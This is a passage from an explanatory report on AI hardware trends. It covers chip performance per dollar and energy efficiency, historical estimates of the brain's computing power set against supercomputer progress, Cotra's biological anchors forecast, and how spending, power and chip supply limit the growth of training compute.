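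Growth has since been faster. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of an average dollar's worth of AI chips rose by 49% a year after inflation between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave this rate in November 2026.

This estimate multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. A chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores no higher. This removes most, but not all, of the benefit of shorter formats, as Nvidia's two Blackwell products show. The GB200 went on sale in late 2024 and the GB300 in 2025. By Nvidia's specifications, both perform about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, but the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's estimate uses the GB300's 4-bit speed, so the last column of the table recalculates it at 8 bits.

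| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 (H100 = 1) | The same at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 1.55 |

For 8-bit calculations, the newer GB300 offers about 12% less performance per dollar than the GB200. This affects the overall trend because the GB300 accounted for over half the spending in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that average performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, doubling every 2.1 years. With the GB300 counted at 8 bits, the doubling time was about 2.6 years, close to the rate before 2021.

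The timing of new products also affects the rate. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to Blackwell. A trend that includes only one such switch is weak evidence for the next decade. Over a longer period, performance per dollar has doubled about every 1.7 years, based on Epoch AI's calculation that the GB300, again counted at 4 bits, delivers 37 times as much as the P100 of 2016.

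Some of the cheapest computing comes from companies that design chips for themselves. Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's comparison uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU but what customers pay Nvidia for an H100, which includes Nvidia's large profit. Avoiding that profit reduces the cost of computing only once.

Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, is meant to be a larger improvement. In announcing Rubin in 2025, Nvidia claimed 3.3 times the 8-bit speed of the GB300 for systems with the same number of packages. Rubin uses a 3-nanometre node instead of an improved 5-nanometre one, which raises transistor density by only 30 to 40%, so most of the gain would have to come from design and higher clock speeds. If a Rubin package cost twice as much as a GB300, its 8-bit performance per dollar would be 1.65 times as high.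 SemiAnalysis had tested the GB200 and GB300 but had not yet added Rubin when it published the third version of its independent benchmark of AI chips.

### Energy efficiency

Energy efficiency has improved at about the same pace. Epoch AI's overview puts the rise at roughly 40% a year but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Other figures support the lower rate. According to the same overview, the B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a rise of 32% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the energy efficiency of whole supercomputers rose by 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

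Designers can still achieve much higher efficiency in the laboratory. Dally's group built a 5-nanometre test chip that performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, with negligible loss of accuracy on the language model BERT. The H100 performs about 5.7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, even with sparsity. But the test chip measured only 0.15 square millimetres and reached this efficiency at 0.46 volts, its lowest voltage, where it ran slowly. A full-size product would also have to power its memory and links.

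### The argument that these gains happen only once

Designers cannot repeat most of the changes that Dally listed. Shortening each number from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. The next halving would leave only four possible values, and the one after that would leave a single bit. Epoch AI concluded that most of the easy gains from shorter formats were over by 2025, with little or no room left.

Matrix instructions have a similar limit. Once the overhead is down to 30 picojoules out of 140, removing the rest would save only 21% of the energy. More generally, a designer can replace a general-purpose circuit with a specialised one only once, and later improvements must come from making the specialised circuit better.

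By a rough calculation, the next decade's gains could be much smaller. If designers move from 4-bit to 2-bit numbers, remove all the instruction overhead and make networks work with only one non-zero weight in four, speed would increase by a factor of about 2 × 1.3 × 2, or 5, compared with 400 for the corresponding factors in Dally's breakdown. With another factor of 2.5 from manufacturing, the total would be about 13-fold in ten years, a doubling every 2.7 years instead of every year. Even this gain depends on 2-bit numbers being accurate enough, which is doubtful for training.

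The best objection is that such a list includes only ideas people already have. Moore made the same mistake in 1975, when he thought cleverness in design was nearly exhausted. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of Dally's talk, that each new processor now requires engineers to invent and test new ingredients.

This objection is weak for number formats, because no invention can store a number in less than one bit without merging it with others. It is much stronger for moving data, because fetching a number from DRAM takes hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it, so putting memory closer to the arithmetic could still save a lot of energy. Dally's own list of future directions includes three-dimensional memory and better communication circuits. These improvements would raise actual speed more than peak speed.

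### A forecast that graphics processors will stop improving

In the 2022 Epoch AI report *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu predicted that graphics processors would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035. The processors would by then perform between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second on 32-bit numbers.

The forecast rests on data from 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Out of 21 possible causes, the model uses two, the size of the transistors and the number of cores, because these explain almost all the growth in speed. It extends both trends until they reach a limit:

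1. Transistors stop shrinking at a size between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres, most likely around 2030.
2. Designers can then still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until a core has too few to work well. This most likely happens around 2033.
3. Speed stays constant after that, because nothing else in the model can raise it.

By late 2026 it was too early to judge the dates, but the model's measure of speed had already become a poor guide to how fast neural networks can run. The fastest chip in Epoch AI's 2023 data, Nvidia's L40, performed 0.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's RTX 5090 of 2025 reached about 1.05 × 10¹⁴, just past the lower end of the predicted range. With matrix circuits, which the forecast leaves out, the GB300 performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, far above the range.

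The model also uses the name of the node as the size of the transistor. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu defended this by showing that names and real dimensions had moved together in the past, but after 2020 they no longer did. If the names were real sizes, going from "5" to "2" nanometres would increase density by a factor of 6.25, but the actual factor was 1.7 to 1.8. A model that uses the names will therefore reach its limit too early and overestimate how fast density grows before then.

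Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also cite a more optimistic argument from 2021 that transistor density could still rise 20 to 100 times. Graphics processors then had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre, and the industry's roadmap implied about a billion by 2028, a 20-fold increase. Stacking layers of transistors would increase density further, and it suits AI well because AI calculations are regular and use a lot of nearby memory.

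Critics of the optimistic view argued that heat already limited graphics processors more than the number of transistors did, so extra transistors would have to stay idle. Defenders of the view answered that designers could run all the transistors at a lower clock rate and voltage. Both points are correct, but designers can't lower the voltage much further.

The 2021 analysis forecast a density of a billion transistors per square millimetre for 2028, which so far looks too high. TSMC's A14 node should have roughly a third of that. Reaching a billion now depends on stacking logic circuits.

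## How much computing machine intelligence was thought to need

Most forecasters who tried to predict when chips would be fast enough for machine intelligence based their target speed on the human brain. They estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then projected the growth of computing to find when computers would reach that speed. Supercomputers reached the best-known targets roughly on schedule, but most of these forecasters said little about how much computing it takes to train a machine before it can do anything useful.

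### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers had already written software that did a similar job for robots. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10⁷ detections a second.
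2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The result depends heavily on the choice to scale by volume in the last step. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would therefore give 10¹². Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he did scale by neurons in an earlier version of the estimate and got 10¹³.

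The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) gives estimates based on the retina less weight for this reason. He adds that nobody knows how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some recent neural network models of retinal cells suggest a higher figure than Moravec's, but Carlsmith considers them even weaker evidence.

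Moravec checked his figure against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. This is weak support for the estimate because nobody had measured that efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if the estimate had been ten times higher.

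### Counting signals between neurons

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper he wrote in 1997, used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and calculated an upper one. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and each has about 5,000 synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals. He assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second and that each signal contains 5 bits:

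10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second, counting each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

The figure of 100 signals a second is far too high for an average. Neurons can fire that fast for short periods, but firing uses too much energy for them to sustain that rate. Carlsmith cites a calculation that the brain's energy supply allows an average of about 0.16 signals a second in the cortex, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With an average between 0.1 and 1, Bostrom's formula gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, much closer to Moravec's figure.

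In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the function of every brain region would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He based this partly on simulations of single regions. One simulation, of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, used 10⁸ calculations a second, which scales up to 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. He also gave a higher estimate of 10¹⁹ for simulating each connection in detail. He got this by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections, 100 signals a second and 1,000 calculations per signal.

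Carlsmith counted signals too, but with the lower firing rate. Between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals a second, give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in the whole brain. In the simplest model, each signal adds a fixed amount to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one operation. Allowing also for the processes that determine whether a neuron fires and that change its connections during learning, he found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

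The Landauer limit implies that the brain, using 20 watts at body temperature, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The equivalent number of arithmetic operations should be lower, since each one usually erases many bits.

| Estimate | What it counts | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, upper estimate | Bits passing through synapses | 10¹⁷ |
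| Kurzweil, lower estimate | Functions of brain regions | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, higher estimate | Detailed simulation of each connection | 10¹⁹ |
| Carlsmith | Signals, firing decisions and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

These numbers are estimates of how much computing might be enough, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might use fewer. A model that copies the brain in more detail than the task requires will also need more computing. Carlsmith cites a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in which the requirement rises from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a simple model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for a simulation of single molecules.

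### Bostrom's dates

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom assumed that this speed would double every 12 or 18 months. He projected that it would reach the lower estimate of 10¹⁴, about six doublings away, between 2004 and 2008. He gave 2015 to 2024 for the upper estimate of 10¹⁷. Those dates match the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which takes 17.3 doublings. The same method gives about 2014 to 2022 for 10¹⁷ itself.

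He did not expect the silicon technology of 1997 to last that long, and thought it would reach its physical limit in about 2007. He expected other methods to take over, including extreme-ultraviolet light, stacked chips, new materials and large numbers of processors working in parallel. Silicon remained in use after 2007, but by then voltages had stopped falling and clock rates had stopped rising, and parallel processors did become the main route to higher speed.

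Bostrom also doubted that Moore's law was much use for prediction beyond about 2012. He wrote that computing power might keep growing after that, but that forecasters would have to rely on studies of what was physically feasible rather than on the past trend. His dates for the upper estimate therefore lie beyond the period for which he trusted his method. The cutoff was sensible, since transistor costs stopped falling quickly at about that time.

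### Reading the law as computing per dollar

In a note to the same paper, Bostrom suggested restating Moore's law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, since designers might find ways to increase computing power without shrinking transistors. In a postscript of August 2000, he gave the example of Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was planning that would get its speed from a huge number of processors, none of them dramatically faster than before. He argued that what matters for machine intelligence is how much computing a sum such as $100 million can buy.

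Speed per dollar is a better measure for AI than transistor density, because neural networks can use many processors at once. It is also stricter than the speed of the world's fastest computer, which can rise because a government spends more. In 2000, IBM was due to deliver a machine with 10¹³ operations a second for $85 million. Japan's Fugaku of 2020 performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ and cost about $1 billion, according to Carlsmith. Speed rose 40,000-fold, but the price rose nearly 12-fold, so speed per dollar rose only about 3,400-fold, or one doubling every 1.7 years before inflation. At Fugaku's speed per dollar, $100 million would have bought 4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, less than half of 10¹⁷. The comparison somewhat understates Fugaku's speed per dollar, because its budget included the development of new technology.

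### When supercomputers reached the targets

IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by October 2005. Bostrom noted in another postscript that this speed exceeded Moravec's estimate and that the date fell within his own range of 2004 to 2008.

The American supercomputer Summit passed the upper target in 2018, when it reached 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in the standard test for ranking supercomputers, which uses 64-bit numbers. Fugaku passed the target's unrounded value, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, in 2020, and the American machine Frontier became the first officially ranked machine above 10¹⁸ in 2022. From 1997 to 2018, the speed of the fastest machine doubled about every 15 months, halfway between Bostrom's two rates.

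A second forecast also proved accurate, partly by luck. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, assumed that computer speeds would double more slowly, every two years, and still expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁷ operations a second before 2019. That date follows only if he started from the planned Blue Gene, which was to reach 10¹⁵ in 2005. The machine IBM had running that year was about a quarter as fast. Doubling every two years from there would have reached 10¹⁷ in about 2022, but supercomputers improved faster than he assumed.

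AI researchers could not use the best supercomputers. Moravec thought nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. The history of AI supported him. According to a passage Bostrom quotes, AI researchers worked with about a million instructions a second for several decades. Computers became much cheaper, but budgets fell just as fast, from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Bostrom therefore allowed up to ten more years for supercomputer speeds to reach AI laboratories. Nvidia's V100, the first of its chips to exceed 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, appeared in 2017, 12 years after Blue Gene/L.

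### What 10¹⁷ operations a second costs in AI chips

The number of chips needed to reach 10¹⁷ depends on the number format. The table uses peak speeds without sparsity. It prices the V100 at about $10,000, Carlsmith's figure for 2020, and assumes $25,000 for the H100. Epoch AI's comparison of performance per dollar then implies about $40,000 for a GB300.

| Chip | Number format | Operations a second | Chips for 10¹⁷ | Cost of the chips |
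|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 800 | $8 million |
| H100 | 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 100 | $2.5 million |
| H100 | 8-bit | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 50 | $1.3 million |
| GB300 | 8-bit | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 20 | $800,000 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 7 | $280,000 |

The 8-bit rows are probably the fairest comparison with a brain. Carlsmith cites measurements suggesting that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and an estimate of 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage. He guesses that 8 bits would be adequate. At 8 bits, about 20 chips, costing under $1 million in total, reach Bostrom's upper estimate. Servers, networks and electricity would add to the cost, and real programs run well below peak speed.

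Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and expected this in the 2020s. At the assumed price, a fiftieth of a GB300 performs 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations a second and costs $800. His forecast was therefore about right if 8-bit operations count, although the chip is only sold whole. In 2009 he was more cautious and predicted that a $1,000 machine equal to the brain was still 20 to 30 years away, according to Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016.

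Kurzweil was much too optimistic about price. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in about 2023, but two GB300s, which reach that speed with 8-bit numbers, would cost about $80,000. The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* explains the error. It puts the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys at

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

Because one exponent sits inside another, the doubling time keeps getting shorter, from 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023. The price-performance of graphics processors in fact doubled only about every two to two and a half years. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil acknowledged that Moore's law would end by around 2019, but he expected new designs to continue the exponential growth. One example was cubes with thousands of layers of circuits, which were not on sale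 by 2026.

### Memory fell behind speed

Bostrom and Moravec both expected memory to keep pace with speed, because computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes, which fitted this ratio. Bostrom concluded that forecasters could concentrate on speed.

AI chips no longer come close to that ratio. A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or one byte for every 17,000 8-bit operations per second. The 20 chips that reach 10¹⁷ together hold less than 6 terabytes. Storing Moravec's 100 terabytes in the same kind of memory would take about 350 chips and cost $14 million. Slower memory is cheaper, but the chips would then spend most of their time waiting for data. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store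 its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Even so, none of these amounts requires one bit per atom. Moravec's 100 terabytes is less than a ten-millionth of the 10²² bits that de Garis allowed for each brain, and large data centres store far more than 100 terabytes on ordinary disks.

### Running a mind and training one

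A brain's processing rate indicates how fast a computer must be to run a finished mind. A machine that learns from examples also has to be trained, which means running it repeatedly while adjusting its weights. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The Go program AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself during training.

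For a language model, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, while running the finished model takes about two. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Writing 20 tokens a second takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations a second, about a sixth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. But a computer running at that speed would need about 74,000 years to complete the training.

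OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, its 2023 model, but outside estimates put the total at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶. The table shows how long a machine running at each estimated speed of the brain would take to perform that many operations.

| Speed of the machine | Training GPT-4 | Training Grok 4 |
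|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations a second | 6,300 years | 160,000 years |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second | 630 years | 16,000 years |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second | 6.3 years | 160 years |

Training GPT-4 in 100 days takes a sustained 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 23 times Bostrom's upper estimate. Training such a model therefore took far more hardware than the brain estimates suggested, although the finished model could run on much less.

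Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998. He expected manufacturers to train robots on large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own, and then copy the result into every robot. If the robot's computer matched his brain estimate, the factory's computer would run at 10¹⁷ operations a second and perform 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, about a sixth of GPT-4's training. But he did not include the factory computer in his date for human-like machines. Bostrom also wrote that a brain-like machine would start with a toddler's ability to learn and would need teaching, but he did not estimate how much computing the teaching would take.

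### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods, reduced that amount over time as algorithms improved, and worked out when falling prices and growing budgets would make it affordable.

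To estimate the amount, she treated the brain as proof that a certain quantity of computing can produce general intelligence. As Epoch AI explains, it is unclear what counts as the computing that "trained" a human brain, so she used six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors:

- The lifetime anchor counts the computing a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ operations.
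- The evolution anchor counts the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Her central estimate was about 10⁴¹.
- Three neural network anchors start with a network that needs about as much computing as a brain to run, and estimate how many examples it would have to learn from. They differ in how long the network must run before it can tell whether it did well, from seconds to years.
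- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

The computation needed for training depends greatly on how long each example lasts. Suppose a network runs at 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹³ examples. Training takes 10²⁹ operations if each example lasts one second and almost 10³⁴ if each lasts a day.

For her lifetime anchor, Cotra raised the figure of 10²⁴ to a central estimate of about 10²⁸, which leaves a wide margin for machines that learn less efficiently than children. She gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

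*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger training runs would drive progress, but says her date no longer looks plausible. It reports that most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much computing as the unadjusted lifetime figure and a five-hundredth of her central estimate for the same anchor, so her adjustment may have been too large. This was a serious weakness, because her forecast depended most on the amount of computing required.

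### Methods that did not come from the brain

The early forecasters knew that hardware was not enough. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient" and expected engineers to get the software by 2029 through reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he did not compare that growth with the growth of hardware, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready in time. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's structure and learning rules by about 2012. He did not predict superintelligence for that date, and in 2008 he put the chance of it by 2033 at less than 50%.

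Neuroscience progressed more slowly than either man hoped. Scientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm in a wide range of situations. He also described an experiment in which two researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change everything. They found patterns in the data but did not learn from them how the chip processes information.

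Engineers made progress without this knowledge. Bostrom had doubted backpropagation, the method of training a network by tracing each error back through its connections, because it worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and became very slow for larger ones. He thought a more brain-like rule might do better. But companies now use backpropagation to train language models with hundreds of billions of weights. Most of these models use the transformer, a design introduced by Google researchers in 2017 that processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

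In 2016, Muehlhauser gave very little weight to forecasts of machine intelligence based on the brain's computing power, partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He also said that hardware and software are hard to separate, since deep learning advanced when researchers matched certain algorithms to graphics processors. In 2005, the supercomputer Blue Gene/L exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI that year. Researchers did not yet have the transformer, and even with it, Blue Gene/L would have needed about 2,400 years to train GPT-4.

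## What slower chip improvement does to AI progress

GPT-4 took months to train instead of millennia because many thousands of chips ran side by side. AI companies also buy more chips every year, so training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold altogether. The effect of slower chip improvement on AI depends on how much of that growth comes from better chips and how long growth from other sources can continue.

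### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

The compute of a training run is its length multiplied by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reach, as Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains. Epoch AI estimated how fast the first three factors have grown for the largest models since 2018.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
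|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | about 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | about 33% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, and faster chips account for little more than a quarter of that growth. Epoch AI measured 4.2 times a year directly, and attributes the difference to models for which some figures are missing. Chips may also have run closer to their peak speed, improving by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had data on this.

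Chips have also become more expensive, so speed per chip has grown faster than the speed a fixed budget can buy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years and their release price every 5.03 years. Speed therefore grew by a factor of 1.62 a year and price by 1.15, so speed per dollar grew by 1.41. Epoch AI has used a yearly factor of 1.35, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47, and estimates 1.49 for chips bought since 2023. A factor of about 1.4 is consistent with all of these.

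Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a leading training run rises 3.5-fold a year. Part of that money pays for longer runs, which have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The remaining factor of 2.5 pays for more hardware in use at one time:

1.4 (price-performance) × 1.4 (length of run) × 2.5 (hardware spending) ≈ 5.

The spending figure is the least certain of these. Another Epoch AI estimate, based on large models since 2016, is that the cost of training rises only 2.4-fold a year.

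In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues tracked systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they started up. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of these systems rose 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each rose 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose about 1.3-fold. Power use doubled each year. The data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and a single undisclosed machine could shift the trend.

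### Three cases for a thousandfold rise

If training compute grows g-fold a year, a thousandfold rise takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln g years. The table applies this formula to present growth, frozen price-performance and frozen spending. Spending means the whole cost of a run, so it rises with the run's length. Two further rows assume slower chip improvement, with price-performance doubling every 2.7 years, the rate the earlier rough calculation gave for the next decade.

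| Spending | Price-performance | Growth of compute per year | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 1.4 times a year | 5 times | 4.3 years |
| Keeps rising | 1.29 times a year | 4.6 times | 4.5 years |
| Keeps rising | Frozen | 3.6 times | 5.4 years |
| Frozen | 1.4 times a year | 1.4 times | 20 years |
| Frozen | 1.29 times a year | 1.29 times | 27 years |

While spending keeps rising, the slower rate of chip improvement delays the thousandfold rise by less than three months, and even a complete halt delays it by only 14 months. Once spending stops rising, it no longer makes up for slower chips, and the slower rate delays the thousandfold rise by more than six years.

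The row with frozen price-performance is too optimistic, though, because it assumes that developers would pay any price. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If a training run costs $300 million today, one with a thousand times the compute would cost $300 billion without better chips, or about $71 billion if price-performance grew 1.4-fold a year. Investors are much more likely to refuse the larger sum, so a halt in chip improvement could itself end the growth in spending.

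*Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) predicts that costs will fall as the total number of chips manufactured grows, because makers learn from experience. If so, a freeze in spending would also slow chip improvement, and the 20 years in the table would be too short.

The calculation also leaves out non-chip costs, experiments and memory. Chips make up only about half of the cost of training, so halving their price lowers the cost of a run by about a quarter. Developers also need computing for experiments, and according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development. The memory capacity and bandwidth of Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Because chip prices also rose, a dollar bought only about 7% more memory each year, and at that rate a thousandfold gain takes about a century.

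### How long spending can keep rising

Epoch AI's sales data show how money and better chips have contributed across the industry. The table adds up the quarterly figures behind Epoch AI's estimate of price-performance, in constant 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
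| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 times | 1.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |

In 2025 better chips contributed more to the growth in new computing than extra spending did. Buyers got 3.1 times as much new computing as in 2024, but would have got only 1.6 times as much if performance per dollar had stayed the same. Part of the gain comes from counting the GB300 at its 4-bit speed, but at 8 bits performance per dollar still rose about 1.7-fold. A single year dominated by a new generation of chips proves little about the long run, but it suggests that the industry as a whole already depends on better chips more than the figures for the largest training runs imply.

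In 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure, Amazon's cloud division more than $100 billion, and OpenAI up to $500 billion over four years on its Stargate project. Pilz and colleagues judged that such sums could pay for a $200 billion machine by 2030. But a bigger budget does not always buy more computing. If TrendForce's forecast is right, higher memory prices will absorb the entire increase in the big cloud companies' spending between 2026 and 2027.

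#### Electricity

Pilz and colleagues think power is a harder limit than money. They started from Colossus, an xAI machine that in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, $7 billion worth of hardware and a power demand of 300 megawatts. If the trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would be 100 times as fast, with 2 million chips, and would need 9 gigawatts. That is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses.

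That projection already includes better chips. With 2025 chips, a machine 100 times as fast as Colossus would need 20 million chips, costing $700 billion, and 30 gigawatts of power. If chips improve more slowly, power could limit AI progress even while investors remain willing to pay. Epoch AI found that the power needed for training grows mainly because developers use more chips, since the power per chip rises by only a few percent a year.

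So far, construction has outpaced the projection. Pilz and colleagues had projected the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for June 2026. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million, with the largest sites approaching a gigawatt. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, also ahead of the trend. The comparison is loose, because a data centre need not work as a single machine. Developers can also get around the limit at any one site by dividing a training run among several, as Google and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5.

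#### Chip supply

Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that AI chip production will grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year until 2030. Production in 2030 would then be between 7 million and 144 million chips, and a machine with 2 million chips would use between 1% and 27% of that year's output.

The supply of AI chips was still growing fast in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The newer chips were also faster, so the total computing power shipped doubled. Across all makers, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

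The computing used in leading training runs has grown 5-fold a year, twice as fast as the 2.5-fold growth in the supply of new computing. Developers did this by running training for longer and using a larger share of the available chips, and neither can increase indefinitely. There is still some room to grow, because from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned machines were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. At the current rate, a developer would use up that factor of ten in 17 months. If training runs then grew only as fast as supply, a thousandfold increase would take 7.5 years, even with continued spending.

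#### The longest useful training run

Longer runs will probably stop contributing first. A long run ties a developer to the hardware and methods available when it began, and a competitor who starts later with better ones can overtake it. Suppose progress makes a month of computing r times as productive each year. A run that has to finish on a given date and lasts L years then achieves an amount proportional to

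L × r⁻ᴸ,

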